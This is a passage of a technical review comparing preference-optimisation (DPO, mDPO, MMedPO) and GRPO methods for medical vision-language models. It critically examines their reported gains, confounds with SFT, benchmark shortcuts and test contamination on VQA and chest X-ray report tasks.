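| Answer | Text-Hallu | Reference answer | The same answer with errors inserted by GPT-4o |
| Answer | Text-Noise | Reference answer | The model's own answer to a noisy copy of the image |
| Answer | IRPO | Of 20 answers by the model, the one closest in wording to the reference | The one furthest from it |
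| Image | Image-Noise | Original image | A copy with noise all over |
| Image | Image-ROI | Original image | A copy with noise on the relevant region only |
| Both | mDPO | Reference answer and original image | The model's answer to a cropped image, and the cropped image itself |
| Both | MMedPO | Reference answer and original image | A false answer by GPT-4o, and a copy with noise on the relevant region |

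Text-Hallu and Text-Noise each have a second version that adds an SFT term (negative log-likelihood, NLL) on the reference answer, which brings the total to nine. No clinician chose between answers for any of the nine variants.

The idea of contrasting images came from work on general-purpose VLMs. *mDPO* (Wang, Zhou et al., 2024) trained a small VLM on 10,000 preference pairs, once with the images and once with all images removed. The two versions scored about the same on a hallucination test. A model trained with DPO can evidently learn which answer sounds better without learning much about the image.

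Their remedy keeps the answer fixed and changes the image. Write $h_\theta(v, y)$ for the log-ratio of answer $y$ between policy and reference model when the input contains image $v$, and let $v'$ be an altered copy of that image. The image-side loss, which Wang and colleagues call conditional preference optimisation (CoPO), is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CoPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\, h_\theta(v, y) - \beta\, h_\theta(v', y)\big).$$

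If training makes the answer "small left pleural effusion" more probable by the same factor for both images, the margin stays at zero. The loss falls only if the factor is larger for the original image than for the altered copy. However, a model can achieve this without any knowledge of effusions, by making answers less probable whenever an image looks noisy.

The full mDPO method adds CoPO to the ordinary DPO loss, along with a term that penalizes making the preferred answer less probable than it is under the reference model. On the hallucination test, which GPT-4 scored from 0 to 6, DPO reached 2.28 and mDPO 2.96, though neither the training nor the testing involved medical images.

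### MMedPO and its reported gains

In *MMedPO*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) adapted both kinds of contrast to medicine. For the false answers, they sampled responses from the model and had GPT-4o pick the one that conflicted most with the reference, or write a new one if none was wrong enough. For the altered images, they used a separate tool to locate the region related to the disease and added noise only there.

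They also weight the pairs. An answer that places a gallstone in the lung is so absurd that rejecting it teaches the model little. Three medical language models therefore take turns to score each false answer for clinical relevance. Each one accepts the previous score or replaces it, until all agree or they reach a limit on the number of rounds. For a noisy image, the weight comes from the tool's confidence that it found the right region. With $s$ for the weight after rescaling, the loss is

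$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MMedPO}} = -s\,\log \sigma\big(\beta\, h_\theta(v, y_w) - \beta\, h_\theta(v', y_l)\big).$$

A pair with a weight of 1 thus influences training twice as strongly as it would with a weight of 0.5. The language models set the weights without access to the image.

Zhu and colleagues reported average relative gains of 14.2 per cent on VQA and 51.7 per cent on report generation over the best earlier preference methods. The report scores measure word overlap with the reference. Their results for LLaVA-Med also include SFT. "Open" questions call for a free answer, scored by recall, and "closed" questions offer a choice, scored by accuracy. IU-Xray is a public set of chest X-rays with reports.

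| Training | SLAKE open | SLAKE closed | VQA-RAD open | VQA-RAD closed | IU-Xray BLEU | MIMIC-CXR BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.3 | 61.3 | 29.2 | 64.0 | 14.6 | 10.3 |
| SFT | 50.5 | 65.6 | 31.4 | 64.3 | 22.8 | 12.4 |
| MMedPO | 54.0 | 73.1 | 36.4 | 66.5 | 23.5 | 12.9 |
| SFT, then MMedPO | 55.2 | 75.2 | 34.0 | 67.6 | 24.0 | 13.3 |

SFT alone produced most of the improvement on reports. The large percentages also depend on which method MMedPO is compared with. Zhu and colleagues report that MMedPO beat the best earlier method on IU-Xray by 61.9 per cent, but its lead over FiSAO, the strongest competing method in their table, was 11 to 15 per cent on each of the three overlap scores. The VQA results are more impressive, especially the rise from 65.6 to 73.1 on closed SLAKE questions. Running MMedPO after SFT raised that score to 75.2, though this model had more training than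 the model trained with SFT alone.

### No clear lead on medical questions

Kim and colleagues measured average accuracy on PathVQA and two radiology datasets, VQA-RAD and SLAKE. The last two columns of the table below give completeness scores for generated chest X-ray reports.

| Training | VQA, LLaVA-Med | VQA, HuatuoGPT-Vision | Reports, LLaVA-Med | Reports, HuatuoGPT-Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
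| None | 38.7 | 49.1 | 15.8 | 21.8 |
| SFT | 41.0 | 51.9 | 11.0 | 21.9 |
| Text-Hallu | 41.3 | 53.2 | 11.0 | 22.3 |
| Text-Hallu + NLL | 42.0 | 51.7 | 13.1 | 22.4 |
| Text-Noise | 39.0 | 51.1 | 17.7 | 22.5 |
| Text-Noise + NLL | 40.6 | 52.4 | 13.1 | 22.1 |
| IRPO | 39.0 | 52.7 | 18.3 | 22.1 |
| Image-Noise | 40.0 | 49.6 | 12.2 | 22.8 |
| Image-ROI | 41.0 | 52.4 | 11.3 | 22.2 |
| mDPO | 41.9 | 50.9 | 12.8 | 21.5 |
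| MMedPO | 40.1 | 51.8 | 10.8 | 22.1 |

All nine DPO variants beat the model before fine-tuning on VQA, which is the comparison most papers make, but on average they scored slightly below SFT. They averaged 40.5 on LLaVA-Med, compared with 41.0 for SFT, and 51.8 on HuatuoGPT-Vision, compared with 51.9 for SFT. Only Text-Hallu beat SFT on both models, by 0.3 and 1.3 points. The three test sets have about 8,200 questions in total, so chance alone can change an accuracy by a point or more.

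A good result on one model also didn't predict a good result on the other. mDPO came second among the variants on LLaVA-Med but second to last on HuatuoGPT-Vision, while IRPO went from joint last to second. A developer who tried several variants on one model and reported the gain from the best one would have little reason to expect a similar gain on another model.

MMedPO did slightly worse than SFT on both models. This differs from the original results, perhaps partly because Zhu and colleagues ran SFT on the datasets they tested on, while Kim and colleagues sampled from each model's general training data.

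Kim and colleagues also varied the length of training. With LLaVA-Med, SFT reached 42 per cent after five passes, as high as the best DPO variants after three. All nine DPO variants got worse with longer training and ended between 33 and 39 per cent. HuatuoGPT-Vision showed no such decline. The researchers took the results as confirmation that extra training alone doesn't explain the gains from DPO, but the LLaVA-Med results suggest that for this model it might.

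### Captions and reports

For text generation, Kim and colleagues split each reference into short statements and used GPT-4o to classify each one as supported, partly supported, contradicted or not addressed by the model's output. Completeness is the share of statements supported, with partly supported ones counting as half. Contradiction is the share contradicted. If the reference contains ten statements and the output supports two, partly supports one, contradicts two and does not address the other five, completeness is 25 per cent and contradiction 20 per cent.

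LLaVA-Med started with a completeness of only 15.8 on 1,031 MIMIC-CXR cases, and SFT reduced it to 11.0. Seven of the nine DPO variants also reduced it. The two that raised it, Text-Noise and IRPO, had the smallest gains on VQA. HuatuoGPT-Vision's completeness hardly changed with any of the training methods. Kim and colleagues note that many of the differences on these tasks are no larger than the variation between runs.

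DPO had a more consistent advantage on captions. The 164 images came from AMBOSS, a question bank for medical exams, and included skin photographs, endoscopy and pathology as well as radiology. On both models, seven of the nine variants contradicted the reference less often than the SFT control did. With Text-Hallu, LLaVA-Med's contradiction score was 13.9, compared with 20.4 for SFT, and its completeness was higher, at 12.2 compared with 9.7. Image-Noise cut contradiction further, to 9.4, but completeness fell to 8.2, below the starting model's 9.1, so the captions may have contradicted the reference less because they said less.

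### Fewer severe errors, more minor ones

Two reviewers then read LLaVA-Med's outputs for 80 cases, 40 from AMBOSS and 40 from MIMIC-CXR. They marked an error as severe if the model had misread the image in a way that could compromise the diagnosis, and as minor if the clinical meaning stayed largely the same.

| Training | Captions: none | Captions: minor | Captions: severe | Reports: minor | Reports: severe |
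|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 7.5% | 82.5% | 15% | 82.5% |
| SFT | 0% | 15% | 85% | 17.5% | 77.5% |
| Text-Hallu | 20% | 30% | 50% | 35% | 57.5% |
| MMedPO | 15% | 17.5% | 67.5% | 35% | 60% |

Text-Hallu cut the number of cases with severe caption errors from 33 of 40 to 20, while SFT left 34. (Kim and colleagues' introduction gives the starting rate as 90 per cent, but in their table that is the share of captions with any error.) The gap of 35 percentage points between SFT and Text-Hallu has a 95 per cent interval of roughly 16 to 54 points, assuming the two sets of outputs are independent, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. This is the study's best evidence that preference pairs added a benefit that SFT did not.

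Kim and colleagues conclude that DPO merely shifts errors from severe to minor. By their own definitions, that shift would matter to a patient. But only 8 of Text-Hallu's 40 captions were free of errors, and half had serious ones, so the model would be of no use in a clinic.

The reports may have improved partly because they became vaguer. Text-Hallu reduced severe errors, but its completeness score fell by nearly a third, and the number of outputs that named a region too broadly (such as "right lung" for "right lower lobe") rose from 9 to 22. Vagueness can't be the whole explanation, because the SFT model had 24 such outputs and still made severe errors in 77.5 per cent of reports.

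One reviewer was a physician specialising in physical medicine and rehabilitation, and the other was a medical student. Their agreement on 30 outputs, measured by kappa, was about 0.9. They compared each output with a radiologist's report or an expert caption, a task that Kim and colleagues thought didn't require specialist training. Kim and colleagues don't say whether the reviewers knew which model had produced each output.

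### Pairs that differ in one visual fact

Kim and colleagues used the review to define four types of error: naming the wrong kind of image, confusing sides or positions, naming the wrong body part, and describing a location too broadly. They then built 10,000 pairs based on these errors. If a reference answer mentions the right lung, GPT-4o changes "right" to "left" and leaves everything else alone. A search also finds an otherwise similar image that shows the problem on the left. Because both images are real, the model can't tell them apart by detecting added noise.

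DPO on these pairs raised LLaVA-Med's VQA accuracy to 45.5, compared with 42.0 for the best of the nine variants and 41.0 for SFT. Accuracy was 69.4 on questions about the type of image, against 56.2 for SFT, and 35.9 on questions about sides and positions, against 30.2 for SFT.

Kim and colleagues trained the SFT model in this comparison on the original 10,000 examples and did not run SFT on the targeted data, so the cause of the extra 4.5 points is unclear. They selected the targeted examples with lists of keywords such as "CT", "lung" and "left", and used the same lists to sort the test questions by error type. Training on more answers about sides and body parts may improve a model's performance on such questions, even without rejected answers.

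The results for the three losses make this explanation more plausible. DPO on the changed answers scored 45.5, CoPO on the changed images 45.6, and the combination 45.4. With CoPO alone, the model never saw a false answer. All three used the same correct answers and their images. SFT on those correct answers would settle the question. A score near 45 would mean that the gain came from the selection of examples, and a score near 41 would mean that it came from the contrast. Kim and colleagues tested the targeted models only on VQA, so it is unknown whether severe errors in captions fell further.

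### Correcting the model's own mistakes

Later in 2026, two groups also used preferred and rejected answers that differ only minimally. Mohammadizadehsamakosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Fine-Grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs*, start from the model's own answer. If it is wrong, they replace only the wrong words to make the preferred answer. If it is right, they insert a plausible error to make the rejected one. Both answers therefore have the model's style.

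To see which words DPO's training signal affects, they first compared three trained models on the same correct chest X-ray reports and recorded which had raised the probability of the medical words most. Their own method did so on 59 per cent of reports, MMedPO on 27 per cent and plain DPO on 14 per cent, while chance would give each a third. Plain DPO raised the probability of the remaining words most more often than either of the others. Their loss therefore sums the log-ratios of only the changed words. They also add a bidirectional KL penalty. Without it, the average GREEN score on reports fell from 80.7 to 58.4.

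Each pair also comes with a copy of the image in which noise hides the relevant region, and the preference is reversed for that copy. This makes sense if the question is whether a lesion is present, because "no" becomes the better answer once the lesion is hidden. It makes less sense for questions about left and right, because hiding an opacity on the right doesn't put one on the left. The reversal contributed little. It raised the average over SLAKE, VQA-RAD and IU-Xray from 69.3 to 69.7, and slightly lowered the score on reports. Adding an image contrast like mDPO's instead of the reversal lowered the average to 66.3.

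On HuatuoGPT-Vision, the full method raised that average from 61.2 to 69.7, while plain DPO reached 64.5. On Qwen3-VL-4B, a general-purpose model, the full method raised it from 63.2 to 67.4, while plain DPO slightly reduced it. Mohammadizadehsamakosh and colleagues also tested every type of pair with every loss. On SLAKE, pairs in the short style of the reference answers gave 62.0 with plain DPO and 63.8 with the new loss. Pairs edited from the model's own answers gave 64.3 and 68.1. The new loss therefore added 1.8 points with the short pairs and 3.8 with the better, edited pairs, whereas the loss made no difference in the targeted experiment of Kim and colleagues. The comparison has no SFT control, even though the models were trained and tested on the same three datasets, a setting in which SFT usually helps. An automatic judge marked the answers, and no clinician read them.

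Hu and colleagues rewrite the model's report to match the radiologist's findings and reverse the preference on a second real X-ray. This avoids the problem with left and right because the rejected report is true of the second image. Their tests also support keeping the model's own wording. On RADAR, a strong report generator, the RadGraph score was 0.346 before preference training. It rose to 0.372 with the full method and to 0.353 when the radiologist's original text was the preferred report.

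Hu and colleagues add pairs for findings that the model got right but was unsure about. If the model correctly wrote "effusion" but gave "consolidation" the next-highest probability, they use a report with "consolidation" as the rejected one. After training, the average uncertainty of correct findings fell from 0.514 to 0.282. They give no such figure for incorrect findings, so the model may have become more confident in general.

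The method also worked outside chest X-rays. On endoscopy reports from the team's own collection, it raised F1 for telling normal from abnormal cases from 0.798 to 0.852, while MMedPO reached 0.834. The baseline in all these comparisons is the SFT model from which preference training began, with no further SFT. The results therefore don't answer Kim and colleagues' question of how preference training compares with more SFT.

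### Seeing better or answering more cautiously

A model can become more accurate on yes-or-no questions without getting better at telling lesions from healthy tissue. If it says "yes" too often, training it to say "no" more often will raise its score. *Measuring and Attributing Evidence Sensitivity in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Gurram, 2026) separated this effect from better detection by editing images. Software painted over the lesion in one copy and, in a control copy, over a patch of the same shape away from the lesion.

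The main measure is the share of erased lesions for which a model denies the finding or refers the case to a doctor, minus the same share for the control copies. Suppose training raises these shares from 60 to 75 per cent for erased lesions and from 20 to 35 per cent for controls. The model now reports fewer lesions that aren't there, but the gap is still 40 points because the model denies or refers more often in both groups and is no better at telling them apart.

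Gurram started from a 4-billion-parameter model already trained on such edited images and tried twelve further changes to its training or design, including DPO and GRPO. Whenever overall usefulness rose, it was because the model had become more cautious. None of the changes made it better at telling erased lesions from intact ones when the test images came from editing software it hadn't seen in training. Gurram had set the success criteria in advance, which makes the negative result more convincing.

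Two trainee physicians still saw the finding in 54.7 per cent of their readings of erased images, so some of the models' apparent false alarms may have been correct. Erasure worked better on colonoscopy images. The result also concerns one small model with a general-purpose image encoder, and doesn't rule out that Hu and colleagues' preference pairs improve their model's perception. Neither they nor the other teams with higher VQA or report scores ran a test that could distinguish greater caution from better perception.

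Preference training can make a model worse at using images. *Prompts Without Evidence* (2026) used an extension of DPO and 17,202 preference pairs to train a small VLM not to cite MRI findings it had no basis for. The model's score rose from 0.153 to 0.459 with text alone but fell from 0.723 to 0.477 with the full set of text and images.

### Which models remain untested

Kim and colleagues tested only 7-billion-parameter models, and said that newer medical VLMs, HealthGPT and Google's MedGemma, might respond differently. Kobayashi and colleagues have since trained MedGemma on pairs that differ in a single finding, but they aimed to correct for omitted findings and did not set out to repeat the nine-variant comparison.

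None of these experiments included HealthGPT or applied preference training to the largest current models. Gurram tested nine of these large models as released, including Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, and they reported between 41 and 62 per cent of the erased lesions as present.

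## GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards for medical image questions (Med-R1)

Much of the work in the DPO experiments went into producing answers to reject. The simplest GRPO recipe needs only questions with known answers and a short program to score the model's sampled answers. The program gives one point for the right option and one for putting the reasoning and the answer between the required tags. No clinician is needed once the answer key is set. The recipe was still in use in 2026, when *InfiMed2* reported training a general medical model with eight samples per question and nine times as much weight on accuracy as on format.

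Lai, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Med-R1*, applied this method to eight kinds of medical image. They trained Qwen2-VL-2B, a general-purpose VLM with 2 billion parameters, on multiple-choice questions from OmniMedVQA. The open part of that dataset has 88,996 questions on CT, MRI, X-ray, ultrasound, microscopy, skin images, photographs of the retina and optical coherence tomography (OCT), which shows the retina in cross-section. OmniMedVQA combines 73 older classification datasets, according to *MedLVR* (2026), so its correct answers are labels that people had given the images for other purposes.

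### Training on one kind of image, testing on eight

Lai and colleagues trained a separate model on each of eight kinds of image, sampling four answers per question, and tested every model on all eight. They did the same with five question types: anatomy, disease diagnosis, lesion grading, recognising the kind of image, and other attributes. The table gives accuracy averaged over all combinations of training and test set. They tested the two untrained models once on each test set.

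| Model | Kinds of image | Question types |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B, untrained | 38.1 | 42.6 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B after SFT | 54.1 | 63.4 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B after GRPO, with written reasoning | 69.9 | 74.6 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B after GRPO, answer only | 72.5 | 75.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-72B, untrained | 68.1 | 72.6 |

GRPO beat SFT by 16 points on the first test and 11 on the second. Lai and colleagues also stress that the small model beat one 36 times its size. But the averages include each model's results on the kind of image it had trained on, which were between 92 and 100 per cent. Without those eight results, the GRPO models with written reasoning average 66.1, slightly below the large model but still 28 points above the untrained small model. Training on one kind of image therefore improved results on other kinds considerably.

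The paper doesn't report separate SFT scores for the kind of image each model was trained on and for the other kinds. If the SFT models also scored about 97 on the kind they were trained on, they averaged about 48 on the others, and GRPO's advantage on those was about 18 points. The paper also gives no settings for the SFT runs, so it is hard to tell how well the team tuned them.

Transfer between question types was uneven. Models trained on any other question type recognised the kind of image 97 to 99 per cent of the time, but the task is easy, and the untrained 7-billion-parameter version already scored 85 per cent. On disease diagnosis, models trained on other question types scored 55 to 60 per cent, above the untrained small model's 37 but below the large model's 66. The model trained on diagnosis scored 98 per cent.

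The 2-billion-parameter model probably scores so high because the training and test questions are similar. Lai and colleagues split the data 80/20 and don't mention keeping each patient's images on one side of the split, so neighbouring slices of one CT scan could appear in both the training and test sets. Each source dataset also has visually distinctive images and a short list of diagnoses, so a model can narrow down the answer by learning to recognise the source.

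### Better answers without written reasoning

For the answer-only version, Lai and colleagues asked the model for a single letter and gave no accuracy reward if it wrote anything outside the answer tags. This version averaged 68.8 on kinds of images absent from training, compared with 66.1 for the version with reasoning. However, it did worse on ultrasound, and the results on question types were mixed.

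Lai and colleagues suggest that the model falls back on reasoning habits learned from general text and invents medical details. The reward doesn't discourage this, because the program checks only whether the reasoning is between the tags. The reasoning also became shorter during training. The gain in accuracy evidently didn't depend on the model writing out a diagnostic argument.

### When every sample earns the same reward

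When the answers in a group are all correct or all wrong, GRPO gets no signal about correctness, and the format point can reinforce wrong answers. Suppose all four answers are wrong and one also lacks the tags. The rewards are then 1, 1, 1 and 0, which gives the three answers with tags an advantage of 0.58 each and the one without tags −1.73, so training makes those three wrong answers more probable.

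Multiple-choice questions partly hide the problem, because guessing produces different rewards within a group. A model that picks at random among four options will give at least one right and one wrong answer in 68 per cent of groups of four answers. GRPO rewards a lucky guess as much as a sound diagnosis. Over many questions, the effects of lucky guesses average out, and training reinforces whatever correlates with the right option, which may be a finding in the image or a quirk in the wording.

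Models rarely guess the right answer by luck when a question lists no options. In *GRASP*, Dong, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained models on questions with answers of one to three words, including many yes-or-no questions. In the first pass over the data, about four in five groups of answers were entirely right or entirely wrong. The starting model failed all sixteen attempts on nearly three-quarters of the open-ended training questions.

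Some teams filter the questions beforehand. In *MedVLThinker*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2025) had a 3-billion-parameter model try each question 16 times, then removed the questions it never got right and those it got right at least seven times. This saves computation but also removes the questions the model most needs help with.

Dong and colleagues keep groups whose answers are all wrong or all right. If all are wrong, they lower every advantage in proportion to the model's recent accuracy $\mu$. If all are right, they raise every advantage in proportion to $1-\mu$. A model that is usually right is therefore penalized more for an all-wrong group than it is rewarded for an all-right one. Lowering the probability of wrong answers doesn't identify the right one, so they add an SFT loss on the correct answer, placed after the model's own reasoning. This loss has the most weight when all samples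 are wrong and none when all are right. Without the adjustment to the advantages, the score on open-ended test questions from the datasets used in training was 2.7 points lower.

### Varying the recipe

Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2025), a different team from MMedPO's, changed parts of the recipe one at a time in *Toward Effective Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for Medical VQA in Vision-Language Models*. They used 10,000 training and 7,000 test questions from PMC-VQA, which GPT-3.5 had written from figures and captions in medical papers. All but one of the trained models started from the instruction-tuned Qwen2-VL-2B, a version already trained to follow requests.

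| Training | Accuracy | Average length of reasoning, in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.3 | – |
| SFT of a small set of added weights (LoRA) | 46.0 | – |
| SFT of the full model | 52.0 | – |
| DPO | 47.0 | – |
| GRPO without earlier instruction tuning | 51.6 | 141 |
| GRPO | 58.0 | 66 |
| GRPO with a reward for medical sense | 59.9 | 64 |
| The same, plus a reward for length | 50.2 | 338 |
| The same, plus a reward for length if correct | 54.7 | 224 |
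| Dr. GRPO | 61.1 | 76 |

The model that started without instruction tuning was 6.5 points less accurate than the one that started with it, and it wrote more than twice as much reasoning.

The reward for medical sense added 1.8 points. It came from two medical language models, BioGPT and BioMistral, which output yes or no for whether the reasoning was medically coherent and accurate. They received only the text, so they could reject a muddled explanation but not a fluent description of a lesion that wasn't in the image.

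Rewarding length did the most harm. It made the reasoning five times as long and lowered the score by almost ten points compared with the same recipe without the length reward. Rewarding length only when the answer was correct halved the drop.

Dr. GRPO, a published variant, removes two normalisations from standard GRPO: averaging over the tokens of each answer and dividing by the group's standard deviation. The averaging penalises each token of a wrong answer less when the answer is longer. Without the division, very hard and very easy questions have less influence. A group with one right answer in eight has 44 per cent as much total weight in the update as an evenly split group, compared with 66 per cent under standard GRPO. Dr. GRPO was the most accurate version, three points above standard GRPO, but Zhu and colleagues report only one accuracy figure per method, and a second run might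 narrow the gap.

GRPO beat full SFT by six points with the same 10,000 questions, but it used more computation because it also generated eight answers per question. The paper doesn't describe the preference pairs used for DPO, so its DPO result is weak evidence of how well DPO works.

### CT slices with the lesion already found

In *MedReason-R1* (2025), Li, Tang and colleagues tested SFT followed by GRPO on a more specialised task. They built about 84,000 questions from slices of 3,042 chest CT scans, with different patients in the training and test sets. The model has to name one of seven kinds of abnormality, such as emphysema or pleural effusion. A correct answer earns 2 points, the right format earns 1, and naming any of the seven permitted categories earns 1.

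| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None, with written reasoning | 22.4 |
| SFT only | 48.5 |
| GRPO only | 47.0 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 52.2 |

Here GRPO alone did slightly worse than SFT alone, and most of the final model's gain came from SFT. The last 3.6 points may be due to GRPO or to more training, since no model received more SFT in place of GRPO. GRPO restored the model's ability to reason before answering. Requiring written reasoning after SFT lowered accuracy from 48.5% to 37.6%, but after GRPO the model scored 52.2% with reasoning and 51.7% without it.

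The task leaves out much of what a radiologist does. Every slice contains one of the seven abnormalities, so the model doesn't have to decide whether there is a lesion. It doesn't have to find the lesion either, because a magnified crop, based on outlines in an annotated dataset, appears in the corner. Even with this help, the model was wrong on nearly half the slices.

Li and colleagues also tested a version of Med-R1 on these questions, and it scored 24.3 with reasoning, close to the score of the untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Med-R1's training on the CT questions in OmniMedVQA helped little on this set.

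### Generating the questions and the reward

Where expert labels are scarce, even an answer key may be missing. In *MedGR2*, Zhi, Guo and Li (2026) propose a method they call generative reward learning. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash writes questions and answers for medical images, a separate reward model scores them, and only the high-scoring ones enter the training set. The team then trains a 7-billion-parameter VLM on this set with SFT and GRPO, and uses the VLM's outputs to help retrain the reward model for the next round. They ran three rounds of about 50,000 questions each.

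The reward model began with 2,000 preference pairs from GPT-4o. It learns from four grades of text: radiologists' original reports score 10, versions with synonyms swapped in score 6, versions with phrases deleted at random score 0, and irrelevant or invented answers score −6. Clinicians contribute through reports they had already written and are not asked to check the new questions.

During GRPO, the reward is 0.8 times the reward model's score plus 0.2 for matching the stored answer. The paper doesn't mention rescaling the scores. If they keep their original range of −6 to 10, a one-point difference in score affects the reward more than matching the stored answer does. The stored answer is machine-written too, so GRPO can reinforce the generator's mistakes.

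Zhi and colleagues report 81.3 per cent on OmniMedVQA after SFT on the dataset's own answers, 85.6 after SFT on the filtered questions, and 87.5 after adding GRPO. By these figures, filtering added more than twice as many points as GRPO. GRPO helped most with small training sets, and with 8,000 filtered examples, SFT alone scored slightly higher.

These totals don't match the detailed results. The final model's scores on the eight kinds of image average 79.5, or about 76 if weighted by the number of questions in OmniMedVQA's open part. The 7-billion-parameter SFT baseline has exactly the same scores as a smaller model on six of the eight, which looks like a copying error. The comparison with Med-R1 is also unfair, because Med-R1 trained on one kind of image at a time and the new model trained on all of them. Filtering generated questions may well be a sound idea, but the size of the gain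 is uncertain.

### Later comparisons with SFT

Some later results support the claim that GRPO generalises better than SFT. *Med-Scout* (2026) describes training models on tasks about the geometry of medical images. On its own benchmark, SFT scored slightly higher than reinforcement learning for one model (74.6 versus 73.8). On six external benchmarks, the SFT models gained almost nothing or got worse, while the models trained with reinforcement learning improved on all six.

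Dong and colleagues found a narrower advantage for reinforcement learning when they removed the answer options from OmniMedVQA. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B on other datasets, using SFT or GSPO, a close relative of GRPO that applies clipping to whole answers instead of single tokens. On open-ended OmniMedVQA questions, the model's score rose from 15.9 per cent to 22.9 with SFT and 22.8 with GSPO. A combined method, which adds the SFT loss on correct answers, reached 25.5. On yes-or-no questions, SFT reduced balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on "yes" cases and on "no" cases) from 63.6 to 47.1, while GSPO reduced it only to 60.8. Reinforcement learning therefore preserved more of the model's existing ability, but it did no more than SFT to teach the model to name what was in an unfamiliar image.

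Jeddi, Shaban and colleagues (2026), in *When Does RL Help Medical VLMs?*, give a likely reason. They compared how often a model's single answer was right with how often at least one of 16 samples was. Reinforcement learning mainly raised single-answer accuracy, on the task it trained on and on closely related ones, and the 16-sample rate limited the gain. SFT raised both. When the test moved to another kind of image, such as from OCT to pathology slides, reinforcement learning changed accuracy very little. This conflicts with the broad transfer in Med-R1, possibly because the OmniMedVQA questions share patterns in their wording and options, whereas Jeddi and colleagues built theirs from fixed lists of classes.

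They therefore recommend SFT until the model's samples usually include the right answer, then reinforcement learning. Applying this to OctoMed, a model with extensive medical SFT, raised its average over six benchmarks from 62.2 to 64.9. On five of the six, all scores are multiples of half a point, which suggests that each benchmark has only about 200 questions. Chance could therefore account for much of the difference.

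In another experiment GRPO had no measurable effect. Wang (2026), in *From Reward Signal to Visual Utility*, ran SFT on a 3-billion-parameter model with 10,000 PMC-VQA questions before adding GRPO. Accuracy went from 52.8 to 52.6 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval for the change of −0.8 to +0.4 points. In about 70 per cent of groups, the answers received different rewards, so a lack of signal wasn't the main problem. But the selected model had been trained on only 500 questions during GRPO, and only a small set of added weights was trainable. The result shows that GRPO doesn't automatically improve on SFT, though a longer run might have helped.

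Some of the gains may not require training on images. Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter VLM with GRPO on text-only medical questions, and its average over six image benchmarks rose from 53.5 to 54.9. Training on image questions helped less. Accuracy on image questions can evidently rise through better medical knowledge or better test-taking, without any improvement in reading images.

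### What a multiple-choice score leaves out

None of the four teams behind Med-R1, the PMC-VQA ablation, MedReason-R1 and the generated questions had clinicians judge the trained models' answers. They base their case for better diagnosis on accuracy, mostly on multiple-choice questions, where the options can make the answer much easier to guess. In one of Lai and colleagues' examples, Med-R1 had to choose whether an abdominal CT scan showed pneumonia, sinusitis, osteoporosis or urinary stones. Anyone who recognises an abdomen can rule out the first two. Med-R1 correctly chose urinary stones after writing that the abnormality was "not immediately clear".

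*RadImageNet-VQA* (Butsanets, Corbière and colleagues, 2025) measured how much answer options help by asking about the same CT and MRI images with and without them. The wrong options were diseases of the same body region, which makes elimination harder. GPT-5 still identified 41.2 per cent of diseases with four options, but only 15.8 per cent without options, which doctors don't have when they read a scan.

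The wording can also reveal the answer. *MedQA-MM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 configurations of open models on six medical image benchmarks. Average accuracy was 62.6 per cent with the full question, 54.0 without the image, and 29.7 with only the options. In 306 questions the correct option was noticeably longer or more specific than the others, and removing this difference lowered accuracy by 6.6 points. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), a text-only model scored 55.3 per cent on the chest X-ray questions and beat two models that received the X-rays. It answered "yes" to 93 per cent of the questions about whether a finding was present.

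The test questions may also have been in the models' training data. Xu, Wu and Ryu (2026), in *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision–Language Benchmarks*, checked whether models assigned a higher probability to a dataset in its published order than in shuffled orders, which would suggest that they had been trained on the published file. All five medical and general VLMs tested did so on a public copy of OmniMedVQA, while an older non-medical model did not. Xu, Wu and Ryu didn't test Qwen2-VL-2B or measure how much exposure raises accuracy. But GRPO rewards a remembered answer the same as one worked out from the image, so training could strengthen either.

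Xu and colleagues found VQA-RAD cleaner in this respect, but its official split has a different flaw. *Advancing Multimodal Medical Capabilities of Gemini* (2024) reports that 202 of the 203 test images also appear in the training set with other questions. A model fine-tuned on that training set is therefore tested on patients whose images it was trained on.

Finally, the questions contain little of what a doctor would know about a case. CT and MRI scans consist of many slices, and ultrasound produces moving images, but Lai and colleagues acknowledge that they used single frames and gave the model no patient context. A shadow on a chest X-ray may suggest infection in a patient with a week of fever and cancer in a long-term smoker who is losing weight. Many questions also assume that something is wrong. When Butsanets and colleagues offered "no pathology seen" as an option more often, the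 accuracy of medical models such as MedGemma fell steadily, while that of general-purpose models stayed fairly stable.

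## GRPO with report-quality rewards for chest X-ray reports (UniRG-CXR)

A short program can mark a multiple-choice answer, but for reports GRPO needs an automatic report score as its reward. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning*, built such a score from several existing ones and used it to train UniRG-CXR at Microsoft Research. (They are not the team behind RRG-DPO.)

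UniRG-CXR starts from Qwen3-VL-8B, a general-purpose VLM with 8 billion parameters, and trains it with SFT and then GRPO. Both stages use the same four collections of chest X-rays, with more than 560,000 examinations from over 80 institutions. SFT makes three passes over the data, and GRPO samples 16 reports per scan. The model receives the current frontal X-ray, the reason for the examination and, where they exist, the most recent earlier X-ray and its report.

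### A reward in two stages

In the first stage, which lasts one pass over the data, the reward for a report is

$$R_1 = 0.370\,\text{BERTScore} + 0.253\,\text{SembScore} + 0.377\,\text{RadGraph-F1}.$$

SembScore runs CheXbert on the generated report and the reference, then measures how similar the two sets of 14 labels are. The weights come from RadCliQ, the combination of scores that Yu and colleagues fitted to radiologists' judgements, so this stage trains the model to do well on RadCliQ.

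This reward only slightly penalizes a report that puts a small effusion on the wrong side. The report's labels match the reference, so SembScore is 1. RadGraph-F1 is 0.71, as calculated earlier, and BERTScore might be 0.9. The reward is then $0.333 + 0.253 + 0.268 \approx 0.85$, compared with 1 for an exact copy of the reference.

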